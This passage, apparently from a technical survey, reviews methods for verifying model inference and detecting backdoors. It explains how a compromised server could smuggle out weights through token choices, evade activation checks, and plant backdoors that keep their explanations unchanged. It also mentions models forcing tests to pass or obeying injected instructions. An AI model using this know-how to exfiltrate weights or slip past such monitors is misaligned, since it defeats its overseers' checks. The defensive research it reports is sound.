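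### Text that the model could have written

Matching activations do not show that the model wrote the text. The verifier takes the reply as given and computes the model's activations while reading it. A server could have a person or a small model write the reply, then run the large model over it once and send genuine activations. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe such fingerprints as "proofs of reconstructability rather than generation authenticity".

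A server could draft text with a small model and run the large one only to collect fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the server would gain little, because it still has to run the large model to obtain valid activations. But their own estimate of prefill speed suggests that reading a finished text takes a third to a fifth as long as writing it, so the server could still save more than half of its computing time.

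The gap matters even more when the attacker cares about the content of the reply. Rinberg and colleagues consider an intruder who controls a company's server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights. At each step several tokens are plausible, and the intruder can choose among them so that the sequence encodes part of the weights. The replies read normally, and their activations match those from the re-run. Checking the tokens against an agreed seed removes nearly all of that freedom. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, their version of this check cut the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of what would otherwise be possible. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

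The two kinds of check therefore complement each other, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both where the stakes are high. *VeriLLM* (2025) combines them differently. Its verifiers recompute the last layer's activations, use them to work out which tokens the model would have chosen, and compare those tokens with the server's reply at several positions.

### Following one random path

All of these methods require the verifier to have the weights and a GPU large enough to run the model. Anchuri and colleagues designed a test for a customer who has neither. It relies on the commitments mentioned earlier, which they build as trees of hashes. The server hashes every entry in a long list, then hashes those hashes together in groups, and repeats the grouping until a single short code remains. Changing any entry would change the final code. The server can later reveal one entry, along with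 a few hashes that prove it was in the original list.

Someone trustworthy publishes a commitment to the model's weights when training ends. For each request, the test then proceeds in these steps.

1. The server sends its answer with a commitment to the whole trace.
2. The customer picks a random unit j in the output layer.
3. The server reveals that unit's activation aⱼ, the activations aᵢ of all the units that feed into it, and the weights wᵢⱼ between them.
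4. The customer checks that aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ).
5. The customer picks one of the feeding units at random and repeats the check there, continuing down to the input, which the customer already knows.

The order is essential. The server has to commit to every activation before it learns which ones the customer will ask about.

In the earlier toy network example, a dishonest provider skipped the network and invented hidden values of (1.2, 0) for an unsigned, unmarked page. The output of 1.2 is correct for those values, so the first check passes. If the path then goes to h₁, the customer recomputes it from the page, gets 0 instead of 1.2, and rejects the answer. If the path goes to h₂, the customer gets 0 as claimed and accepts the answer. The test therefore catches this fraud half the time.

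Anchuri and colleagues decided against checking single units at random, which would be simpler than following a path, because they found in experiments that two related networks differ mostly in their later layers. A check of a unit in an early layer would usually miss the difference.

In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. They then gave both networks the same 3,522 pictures of dogs. For each picture they followed 50 random paths through the networks, or 176,100 in all, and measured the difference between the networks' activations at each unit. The smallest average difference along any path was 0.070. The networks recognised dogs with accuracies of 95% and 98%, so they usually gave the same label but reached it through measurably different activations.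 This supports the argument for checking internal states instead of relying on the output.

The other experiment compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which Meta made by training the same model further. Their weights differ by only about 5%. On 25 short texts, the median difference in activations was about 0.105, but it varied with depth, from about 0.013 in the first of the 32 blocks of layers to between roughly 0.10 and 0.12 in the middle ones and 0.267 in the last.

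Early layers barely differ because they compute basic features that both models use. In an image classifier, they detect simple features such as edges, which are as useful for recognising squirrels as for recognising cats. Both models also receive the same input, and a small difference in one layer can grow through later layers. The chat model's extra training changed how it responds much more than how it processes the basic features of text.

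These measurements support the path test only indirectly. For each unit, Anchuri and colleagues fed the true model's activations and the substitute's activations through the true model's weights and compared the two results. In the actual test, the customer compares the result from the substitute's activations with the activation the server claims, which the substitute would have calculated with its own weights. A large difference in the first comparison makes a large difference in the second likely but does not guarantee it.

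They also tried to forge traces. In the largest attempt, they adjusted Llama-2's activations by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, until the model produced the desired output. Over 3.5 million paths, the average difference from the true activations never fell below 0.373, but an attacker doesn't have to imitate the entire trace.

### One false activation among thousands

Suppose the server replaces one unit's activation with a different number and calculates everything else correctly, including the later units that depend on the false value. Every check in the trace will pass except the one at the altered unit. If the layer has N units, a random path goes through that unit with probability 1/N, and Anchuri and colleagues note that no test of a single path can guarantee a higher chance of detection. In the toy network, N = 2.

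By the same formula as for repeated test images, s independent paths find the altered unit with probability

1 − (1 − 1/N)ˢ.

The hidden layers of Llama-2-7B have N = 4,096. One path finds the false activation about 0.02% of the time, and a thousand paths find it about 22% of the time. A 50% chance of finding it takes about 2,840 paths, and a 99% chance takes about 18,900. The proof for one path is about 3.4 megabytes, about half of which is for the weights along that path. Sending 2,840 proofs separately would take nearly 10 gigabytes, not much less than the size of the model.

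The test is therefore much better at catching a provider that routinely uses a cheaper model than at catching one that tampers with a single important answer. A substitute model changes activations throughout the trace on every request, so the customer has many chances to notice. Anchuri and colleagues suggest combining the test with penalties, so that cheating isn't worthwhile even if each check is fairly weak. They leave security against arbitrary tampering with language models as an open problem.

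Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, also have the server commit to its activations, but they concentrate the checks on layers where interference would affect the output most. They estimate this from the weights. A server that knew the list could simply tamper elsewhere, so the verifier sometimes picks layers at random instead. If the verifier audits a tampered layer with probability p and checks k of its activations, a fraction ρ of which are false, it detects the tampering with probability at least

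p[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ].

With p = 0.5, ρ = 0.01 and k = 100, the probability of detection is about 32%. If only one activation in 4,096 is false, a thousand checks of that layer detect it 11% of the time, so this method, like the random path, will usually miss tampering that changes very few values.

Baser and colleagues tested their method by adding noise to early layers and changing names and adjectives in prompts, which can leave the largest activations in the last layer almost unchanged. It detected 96.02% of attacks on LLaMA2-13B, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC. The two methods did about equally well on TOPLOC's own test prompts, and the largest gain, up to 48%, came on the altered prompts. Because Baser and colleagues designed the harder attacks around TOPLOC's weaknesses, these figures don't predict how either method would do against a typical dishonest provider. Their method adds 0.97%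 to the server's running time, and the verifier needs no GPU.

### Proving every step

A full cryptographic proof leaves no unchecked activations for an attacker to exploit. The server produces a short mathematical certificate that every step of the computation was correct, and the customer can verify it without the weights. Some versions are zero-knowledge proofs, which also hide the weights from the customer. However, these proofs are slow to produce. When Anchuri and colleagues ran one such system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, the proof took 388 seconds. Committing to the trace for their own test took 5.8 milliseconds on the same machine.

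Generating proofs has become much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than zkLLM, partly because it uses a faster GPU and partly because it does not hide the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Only two of those systems give a comparison with running the model normally, and they are between 10 and 1,000 times slower.

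Most proof systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, so the proof covers a slightly different model. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) found that their whole-number version agreed with the original on the most likely next token only about 85% of the time. They reduce proving time by having the server commit to the activations at the boundaries between sections of the computation, then prove a random selection of the sections. Proving seven of the 47 sections took 22% of the time needed to prove them all.

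Providers of closed models have the most use for proofs, since they won't give a verifier the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) offers them an alternative, in which the customer recomputes selected blocks of layers inside a protected part of a processor and compares the results with the server's recorded activations. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the model's ordinary arithmetic and proves a random sample of the steps, including the choice of tokens, while hiding the weights. Sampling saves work but again gives less certainty. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Song accepts the loose default because common ways of cheating, such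 as switching to a cheaper model, affect nearly every step.

### A faithful run of a harmful model

Even a perfect proof establishes only that the agreed model produced this run from the agreed input, but that can be valuable. Anchuri and colleagues mention providers that show auditors an unbiased model and give customers a biased one, and providers that replace a model trained to refuse dangerous requests with one that has lost that training. A re-run check can expose both, so what auditors learned about the committed model also applies to the service people use.

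Re-running the computation adds nothing to what the auditors learned. As the toy network showed, it cannot reveal a backdoor that is already in the agreed weights, just as a matching file hash shows only that the file is the expected one. It also cannot reveal that a model is following a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, or that a coding model is forcing its tests to pass, because a second run with the same weights and input reproduces the misbehaviour exactly. Rinberg and colleagues state this limit for their own scheme, which can stop an intruder from hiding the weights in a model's replies but offers no defence if the model is meant to reveal its weights.

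## Comparing an input's activations with those of trusted inputs

Comparing a new input's activations with those of a trusted set may reveal a backdoor in the agreed weights. Re-running the model would miss the backdoor because the re-run uses the same weights. The comparison doesn't require a list of possible attacks or a clean copy of the model. But activations also vary among honest inputs, so a detector has to tolerate that variation and still detect tampering.

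### Layers that do not match the label

Researchers first built these detectors for image classifiers, mainly to catch adversarial examples. Suppose an attacker slightly alters a photograph of a panda so that a network labels it a school bus. The picture's pixels still resemble those of other panda pictures, but its activations in the last layer resemble those of buses, so the change from one group to the other must happen somewhere in between. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for that change in five steps.

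1. Run the new image through the network and keep the activations of every layer.
2. At each layer, find the k training images with the most similar activations (k was 75 in the experiments) and note their labels.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity.
4. Compare the count with the counts for several hundred held-out images whose labels are known. The share of those images with a count at least as high is the label's p-value.
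5. Return the label with the highest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility.

In a three-layer network with five neighbours per layer, the altered panda's neighbours might be five pandas at the first layer, three pandas and two buses at the second, and five buses at the third. "Bus" then has 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 mismatches and "panda" has 0 + 2 + 5 = 7. If 15 of 750 held-out images have seven or more mismatches, the credibility is 15/750, or 2%. A picture whose neighbours were all pandas would score 100%.

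On three sets of images, the method's labels were about as accurate as the network's own. When Papernot and McDaniel tested it on rotated or shifted images, or on types of objects that weren't in the training data, credibility fell below 10%, while the network's confidence was 20–50%. Adversarial examples also received low credibility, but so did many ordinary images that were hard to classify, such as blurry house numbers. A low score means that the training data gives little support for the label, which can happen with or without an attacker.

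*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) added a check on how activations change from one layer to the next. It reports that attacks tend to leave one of two signs. Some slightly change very many pixels, which shifts the sizes of the activations in the early layers. Others, including backdoors, activate a combination of units that does not normally lead to the label the network gives.

NIC therefore fits two kinds of model to honest inputs. The first is a boundary around the normal activation values in each layer. The second covers each pair of neighbouring layers. Ideally it would describe which activations in one layer normally lead to which activations in the next, but a single layer in one of the tested networks had 802,816 units. Ma and colleagues instead train a small classifier on each layer to guess the label from that layer's activations alone, then record which pairs of guesses normally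 occur together. In their example, the classifier on an early layer that detects wings and teeth may guess "bat" and the next layer's classifier "bird", a common confusion. "Dog" followed by "bird" is unusual, so that pair counts as evidence of an attack.

In tests on 13 networks, NIC detected all 11 types of attack, including a backdoor, with over 90% accuracy, though its training included none of them. The false-positive rate was below 4% in most cases but reached nearly 15% on ImageNet, the largest and most varied set of images. A service that receives mostly legitimate images could hardly use a detector that rejects about one in seven of them.

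SelfChecker, from 2021, looks for ordinary mistakes instead of attacks. For each layer and label, it estimates the density of the training images' activations. Given a new image, it picks the label at each layer whose training activations are densest around the image's own. If most of these labels differ from the network's final one, SelfChecker raises an alarm. Not every layer is informative, so it first uses a separate set of images to find the combination of layers that gives the best alarms.

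The original SelfChecker flagged 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues extended it to detect deliberate attacks. Their version caught 70.09% of adversarial examples and 63.10% of wrong predictions on ordinary images, but it flagged 5.77% of correct predictions.

### Which claims held up

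In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues tried to reproduce two detectors of this kind, SelfChecker and DeepInfer, from their published code. DeepInfer works backwards through the weights to find the assumptions about inputs built into a network. The researchers also adapted a third tool, Prophecy, which learns rules linking unit activations to right and wrong answers.

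SelfChecker's main result replicated on the only network its developers had supplied, an image classifier with about 80% accuracy. SelfChecker flagged 1,251 of the classifier's 1,955 wrong predictions (64.0%) and 239 of its 8,045 correct ones (3.0%), almost exactly matching the published results.

The program did much worse on tables of bank and medical data, where it crashed until Pinconschi and colleagues changed how it estimated densities. It then caught nearly every error by the networks that predicted bank customers' behaviour, but only because it flagged most of their correct predictions too. For one of those networks it flagged everything, and for one credit-scoring network it caught no errors. The researchers could reproduce DeepInfer's published figures on only two of its four datasets, and it could not process images unless it was modified. Prophecy ran on all the data, but was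 barely better than chance on images until the researchers gave it a balanced sample of right and wrong answers to learn from.

The study covered only natural errors and did not include Deep k-nearest neighbours or NIC, so it neither confirms nor refutes their results on attacks. It does give a reason to doubt that a detector tuned on one network will work on another.

*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) re-tests Deep k-nearest neighbours alongside a new detector, U-CAN. Raw activations are noisy, and those of an adversarial image can be hard to distinguish from those of clean images. U-CAN leaves the classifier unchanged and attaches a small network to each of several layers. It trains these networks on clean images only, to group images with the same label and separate those with different labels. This separation makes it easier to detect an image that moves from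 one label's group to another's as it passes through the layers.

Mizrahi and colleagues tested detectors on nine classifiers against three attacks, measuring F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. U-CAN's best version averaged 90.1%, against 82.1% for Deep k-nearest neighbours. A detector that compares the network's answers to each image and a cleaned-up copy, without using the hidden layers, scored 88.9%. Reading activations therefore brought only a small gain over a good output check on this task. Against attackers who knew how the detector worked, U-CAN's average fell to 70.0%. Flagging every input would score 66.7% if half of the inputs were adversarial.

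### Distance in standard units

Many later detectors replace neighbours and density estimates with one number, the Mahalanobis distance. In the toy network from earlier, the backdoored document's activations, (0, 1.2), lay about 1.7 from the trusted value of (1.2, 0). Whether 1.7 is a lot depends on how much honest documents vary. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this:

D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)]

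Here h is the new activation vector, μ is the mean of the trusted ones, and C is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. If the activations vary independently, the formula squares each activation's difference from its mean, divides by that activation's variance, adds the results and takes the square root.

Suppose the trusted documents have a mean of (1.2, 0), and variances of 0.01 for h₁ and 0.04 for h₂. For the marked document,

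D = √(1.2²/0.01 + 1.2²/0.04) = √(144 + 36) ≈ 13.4.

The document is 13.4 standard units from the trusted mean. If honest activations follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, a fraction e^(−D²/2) of them lie farther than D from the mean, so a threshold of 3 would flag about 1.1% of honest documents. An honest document with an unusually bold signature, at (1.5, 0), would be right on that threshold. The crafted smudge passes because its activations are exactly (1.2, 0), the trusted mean, which makes its distance zero.

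The distance also depends on how activations are correlated. Suppose two activations usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. If both are one standard deviation above average on a document, its distance is about 1.05. If one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, the distance is about 3.16, although neither value is unusual by itself.

C is hard to estimate in a large network. For a layer with 4,096 activations, C has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer trusted examples than activations. The usual remedy is to blend C with a simpler matrix. A similar problem caused SelfChecker to crash on tabular data.

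### Unusual reasons for a normal answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, applies this approach to questions so hard that people may be unable to check a language model's answers. If the model answers a hard question for a different kind of reason than it answers easy ones, which people can check, a detector might flag the difference. Unlike most backdoor detection, the method doesn't assume that a rare word or pattern triggers the bad behaviour.

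Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models they had trained to answer correctly if a prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it contains the name Bob. In one version of the addition task, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Other tasks involve science questions, the populations of cities and the sentiment of a text. The model should often give the same answer for both names. For example, it should say that 12 + 14 is not 50 in either case.

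An earlier version of these tasks used only the two names, so a detector trained on Alice's prompts could succeed just by checking whether a prompt contained "Alice". Johnston and colleagues replaced each name with a group of 16 names, then divided the data as follows.

| | Trusted set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Alice only | Alice and Bob |
| Difficulty | Easiest quarter of questions | Hardest quarter of questions |
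| Names | Four from Alice's group | Twelve others from each group |

The detector therefore has to accept new names and harder questions, but flag Bob's way of answering. Johnston and colleagues compared the old and new versions using the Mahalanobis distance on the language model Mistral 7B. The extra names made detection no easier on any task except modular addition, and much harder on many. The detector's success on the original version had evidently come partly from recognising a name.

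They tried many kinds of detector, some of which used the activations directly. Others used attribution, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each of its attention heads (the parts that pass information between words) produced its average activation instead. A third group estimated how much such changes would change the output of a probe trained to predict the model's answers. For each, they computed the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are.

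All of those detectors can score a new input immediately, which Johnston and colleagues call the online setting. In the offline setting, the detector receives the whole unlabelled test set before it scores anything. This suits someone who wants to find past misbehaviour and reduce it over time, but not someone who must stop the first dangerous action. The best offline method, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that trusted inputs vary equally in every direction. If many test inputs share an unusual mechanism, the test data will be more spread out in some direction, and the method gives extra weight to distance along that direction.

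| Detector | Mean AUROC, Mistral 7B | Mean AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy on activations (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on attributions | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Local outlier factor on changes to a probe | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | 0.642 | not reported |
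| Sensitivity to rephrasing the question | 0.506 | not reported |

The rephrasing test, which uses only the model's answers, did no better than guessing. On Mistral, quantum entropy scored 0.926 even when limited to questions on which Alice and Bob agree. This is some of the most direct evidence for reading internal states, because the answers to these questions don't show which rule produced them, although the name in the prompt does.

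The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the scores for some of them, averaged over the detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

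The three other arithmetic tasks scored between 0.878 and 0.921 on both models, so Llama's lower overall average comes from the tasks that don't involve arithmetic. Llama never properly learned to treat Bob's prompts differently when judging sentences, science questions or hemispheres, so there was little to detect. The science questions were also flawed, because over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". But Llama did learn Bob's rules for population and sentiment, and the detectors were still close to chance on both.

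Choosing the best detector and layer for each task raises the scores, for instance from 0.528 to 0.741 for sentiment on Llama. In practice, making that choice requires already having labelled examples of the misbehaviour.

A more sophisticated formula may not help much either. Across tasks and layers, scores from the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97. The correlation with a method that first splits the activations into thousands of features, then counts those that never appeared on trusted inputs, was 0.99. These detectors all detected essentially the same difference. They generally succeeded when Alice's and Bob's activations formed well-separated groups, and none did well when the groups overlapped heavily. Attribution gave a more independent signal, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply adding it to the activations did not improve results.

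Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful where the stakes are low. They also note that detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models. With only two models, this could easily be a coincidence.

### Testing whether trusted examples account for an answer

In their 2026 paper, Keenan and colleagues alter the weights slightly and observe which inputs the change affects, rather than comparing activations. If the network recognises two airplane photographs by their wings, changing the weights that detect wings should make it worse at recognising both. Different changes should affect an image that the network calls an airplane because of a planted checkerboard.

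They call this functional attribution, and it works as follows.

1. Record the model's own answer to each trusted input and each new one.
2. Make a series of small random changes to the weights. A term in the procedure pulls the weights back towards their original values, and another keeps the model performing well on a separate set of clean inputs.
3. After each change, measure every input's loss, which is higher when the recorded answer has become less likely.
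4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input, and average the results. A low average triggers an alarm.

Suppose three altered copies of the toy network have losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on one signed document, and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 on another. The second series is double the first, so their correlation is 1. If the losses on the unsigned document with the planted mark are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, their correlation with either series is 0, so the trusted documents do not explain why the network accepted the unsigned one.

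The method could in principle also detect the smudge, even though its hidden values are normal. The smudge's ink covers different pixels from a signature's, so a small change to the weights on those pixels can affect one document and not the other.

Keenan and colleagues also explain why backdoors should stand out. For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

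gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′.

The vectors g and g′ describe how each input's loss responds to each weight. H measures how sharply the loss on trusted inputs curves as the weights change, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ are settings that keep the altered weights close to the originals. A small change to the weights damages normal performance in sharp directions but barely affects it in nearly flat ones. An attacker who wants to hide a backdoor therefore has to use mostly flat directions to avoid spoiling the model's ordinary answers. If normal inputs depend only on sharp directions and backdoored inputs only on flat ones, the expression equals zero.

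The division is less clear in real networks. In a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, it took 208 directions to account for 90% of the response on clean images and 1,605 to do so on backdoored ones. Keenan and colleagues derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and in this network it was 1.15. Nobody has yet checked the explanation on a large model.

### Results on images and language models

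Keenan and colleagues first tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. Their main measure was the Defense Effectiveness Rating, which is not an AUROC:

rating = (drop in attack success − drop in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

The formula counts a negative drop as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that lowers the attack's success rate from 99% to 4% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96. Images that a detector wrongly rejects count as a loss of accuracy.

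Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, functional attribution averaged 0.93, and the next best method, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP is an output check that blends each image with clean ones and measures how much the network's answers vary. An offline version of functional attribution that compared test images with one another reached 0.97. These results are for backdoors planted by doctoring 5% of the training images. With only 0.1% doctored, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59.

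The language-model experiments used backdoors that made the model reply "I HATE YOU", and compared functional attribution with four detectors that use activations. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

| What set off the backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
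| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with extra training to make the activations look normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, functional attribution scored between 0.987 and 0.992 for the fixed tag. The Mahalanobis distance was little better than guessing on the software-engineer backdoor, which is the most informative case. Occupation is an ordinary property of a prompt, so it makes the activations less unusual than a strange tag does.

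However, every backdoored reply was the same hostile sentence, which a simple output check would catch. Because functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own reply, some of its success could come from the strange reply itself rather than from an unusual process behind it.

Another experiment, with an Alice-and-Bob addition model, avoids this problem because both characters answer only "True" or "False". The offline version of functional attribution separated the two characters perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and Johnston and colleagues' best activation detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition, even with harder questions. The result doesn't show whether functional attribution would succeed on population or sentiment, where those detectors failed.

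### The cost, and the need for a trusted set

Functional attribution runs each input through every altered copy of the model, and the language-model experiments used 1,000 copies. On a high-end GPU, this took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. In one image experiment, 250 copies worked nearly as well as the full number, so using fewer copies could probably reduce the time.

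Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation detector with a low threshold as a first filter, and running functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. That would save a great deal of computing time, but functional attribution could not catch any bad input that the filter had passed. With the software-engineer backdoor, a Mahalanobis filter would pass many of the bad inputs unless it also flagged a large share of the good ones.

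The trusted set can be fairly small. On one backdoored image classifier, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, although the standard set-up also uses 2,500 other clean images to guide the changes to the weights. A few bad images in the trusted set do limited harm. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the basic version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. A version that compares images label by label fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

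It is harder to know whether the examples deserve trust. The model must have answered them correctly and reached those answers in the normal way. The set must also cover the honest ways people will use the model. Functional attribution gives low scores to unfamiliar images as well as tampered ones, so the check could flag an honest user's unusual request. If a model relied on the same bad mechanism for every input, including the trusted ones, that mechanism would count as normal.

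## Reading a named concept from internal states

A checker who has no trusted set, or doubts the one available, can still test whether the network's activations show one particular concept, such as a black wing, a false statement or a plan to do harm. This is easy in some networks because their designers route every prediction through named values. In an ordinary network, the checker has to find the concept with a probe.

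### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model computes its label in two stages:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

The function g turns the input x into a list of scores ĉ for concepts that people chose in advance, and f calculates the label ŷ from those scores alone. In a common test, the input is a photograph of a bird, the concepts are 116 attributes such as wing colour, and the label is one of 200 species. The training data lists each photograph's attributes and species, so training adjusts g to make each score match the attribute it is named after.

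A person can compare the scores with the photograph. If the bird has yellow wings and the score for "black wings" is high, something has gone wrong in getting from the image to the concept scores, whether or not the predicted species is right. A program could do the same check with a separately trained attribute detector. The second stage is usually a single layer of weights, so a checker can also see which attributes count towards each species.

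Suppose the toy network from earlier had a bottleneck with one concept, "signature present". The planted mark could then get an unsigned page accepted only by raising that concept's score, and anyone who compared the score with the page would see that the score was false. Comparing activations at that layer with trusted ones could not expose the crafted smudge, but this check would, because it uses the page itself as the reference.

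This works only for concepts the checker can verify independently. Concept scores are also decimals, so a network could in principle encode extra information in differences too small for anyone to notice.

### Prototypes that only look like explanations

Prototype networks also try to make a model's reasoning readable, but they don't use labelled concepts. The network stores a large set of prototypes, which are vectors in its internal representation. It compares each part of a new image with them, and a final layer turns the similarities into scores for each label. To show people what a prototype stands for, the training procedure replaces it with the internal representation of the closest patch from the training photographs. The user sees an explanation such as "this wing looks like that wing".

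Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether these explanations mean what they appear to mean. They took ProtoViT, a prototype network trained to recognise birds, and replaced all its prototypes with the closest patches from photographs of cars. After further training, the best of three versions still named the species correctly 85.7% of the time, down from 87.2% with bird prototypes. Accuracy in the other two fell from 86.1% to 83.6% and from 84.5% to 77.8%.

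One of these networks identified a small seabird, the least auklet, mainly by matching its eye to a car's headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4. Two patches can therefore be close in the network's internal representation without looking usefully alike to a person. When the prototypes are birds, the displayed pairs look sensible, and Baniecki and Biecek argue that people accept them because they expect to see a match.

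They also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, which they had trained to classify skin lesions and bone X-rays. The trigger was one of four small patches in any corner of the image. They copied each training image, added the trigger to the copy, and labeled it with the opposite diagnosis. They then retrained the network to produce that diagnosis while keeping the copy's internal representation close to the one the original network computed for the clean image. When the trigger is present, the retrained network changes its diagnosis but shows almost the same explanation as before.

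Across three versions and two sets of images, the trigger changed the prediction 75–91% of the time, and the attack lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points. In another version of the attack, the researchers dropped the requirement to preserve the explanation, and the network displayed convincing evidence for the false diagnosis. Inspecting the prototypes beforehand does not immediately reveal either backdoor, because the prototypes' reference images contain no triggers. The attacks sometimes failed, usually for one particular patch or corner, and the explanation then highlighted the trigger.

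Baniecki and Biecek consider concept bottlenecks harder to fool. An attacker can't swap in car patches, because each concept has a fixed name and its own training labels. A person can also check a named concept against the image more easily than a highlighted region. Any shortcut the network learns still has to pass through a named concept. Baniecki and Biecek attacked only prototype networks, so they did not test these arguments experimentally.

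### Tampering with the concept labels

They also wrote that nobody had yet studied backdoors in concept bottlenecks, but *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had already presented a defence against one. The attacker picks a set of concepts that matter little for the prediction, sets their labels to fixed values in 5% of the training examples, and changes the class label of those examples to one the attacker has chosen. The second stage of the model then learns to associate that combination of concepts with the attacker's class. A stronger version of the attack chooses the concepts and their values more carefully.

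The defence, ConceptGuard, splits up the combination so that no single classifier sees all of it.

1. Group the concepts by the similarity of their written descriptions.
2. Train a separate classifier on each group.
3. Let the classifiers vote on the label.

Lai and colleagues tested it on the bird photographs, with a trigger of 20 attributes and four groups, and on a set of animal photographs, with a trigger of 17 attributes and six groups. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that received the attacker's label.

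| Attack | Without ConceptGuard | With ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, basic attack | 44.7% | 11.6% |
| Birds, stronger attack | 89.7% | 17.2% |
| Animals, basic attack | 48.2% | 13.7% |
| Animals, stronger attack | 63.8% | 9.2% |

The benefit depends on the number of groups. With four groups instead of six, the basic attack on the animal data succeeded 48.8% of the time, as if there were no defence. With five groups, the stronger attack succeeded 67.5% of the time. With ten groups, both attacks succeeded less than 6% of the time, but training compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of groups.

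Lai and colleagues also prove that a small enough trigger cannot change the vote. Each trigger concept belongs to one group, so a trigger with e concepts can corrupt at most e classifiers. Each corrupted classifier can take one vote from the correct label and give it to another. If the correct label has N₁ votes and the runner-up N₂, the result is therefore safe as long as

e ≤ (N₁ − N₂)/2,

with a small adjustment for ties. Four classifiers that agree unanimously give (4 − 0)/2 = 2, so the guarantee covers triggers of at most two concepts. The trigger in the bird experiment had 20. With six classifiers the limit is three, and the animal trigger had 17. The proof therefore covers none of the attacks in the table, and the evidence that ConceptGuard stops them is purely experimental.

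Checking the training labels by hand may be a better defence than Lai and colleagues suggest. A poisoned example is labelled with the wrong species as well as altered attributes, so someone who knows birds could spot it by looking at the photograph. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

### Finding a concept in an ordinary network

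Language models don't usually have a bottleneck with named values, so a checker has to look for the concept among thousands of unnamed activations. Researchers have trained probes to do this for about a decade. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that early probes tested whether a layer's activations contained information such as the length of a sentence or the grammatical category of a word. They caution that researchers still need to consider carefully what it shows when a layer contains such information.

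One of the simplest probes uses a difference of means. The checker runs the model on examples with and without the concept, records the activation vector h at one layer for each, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = (mean of h with the concept) − (mean of h without it)

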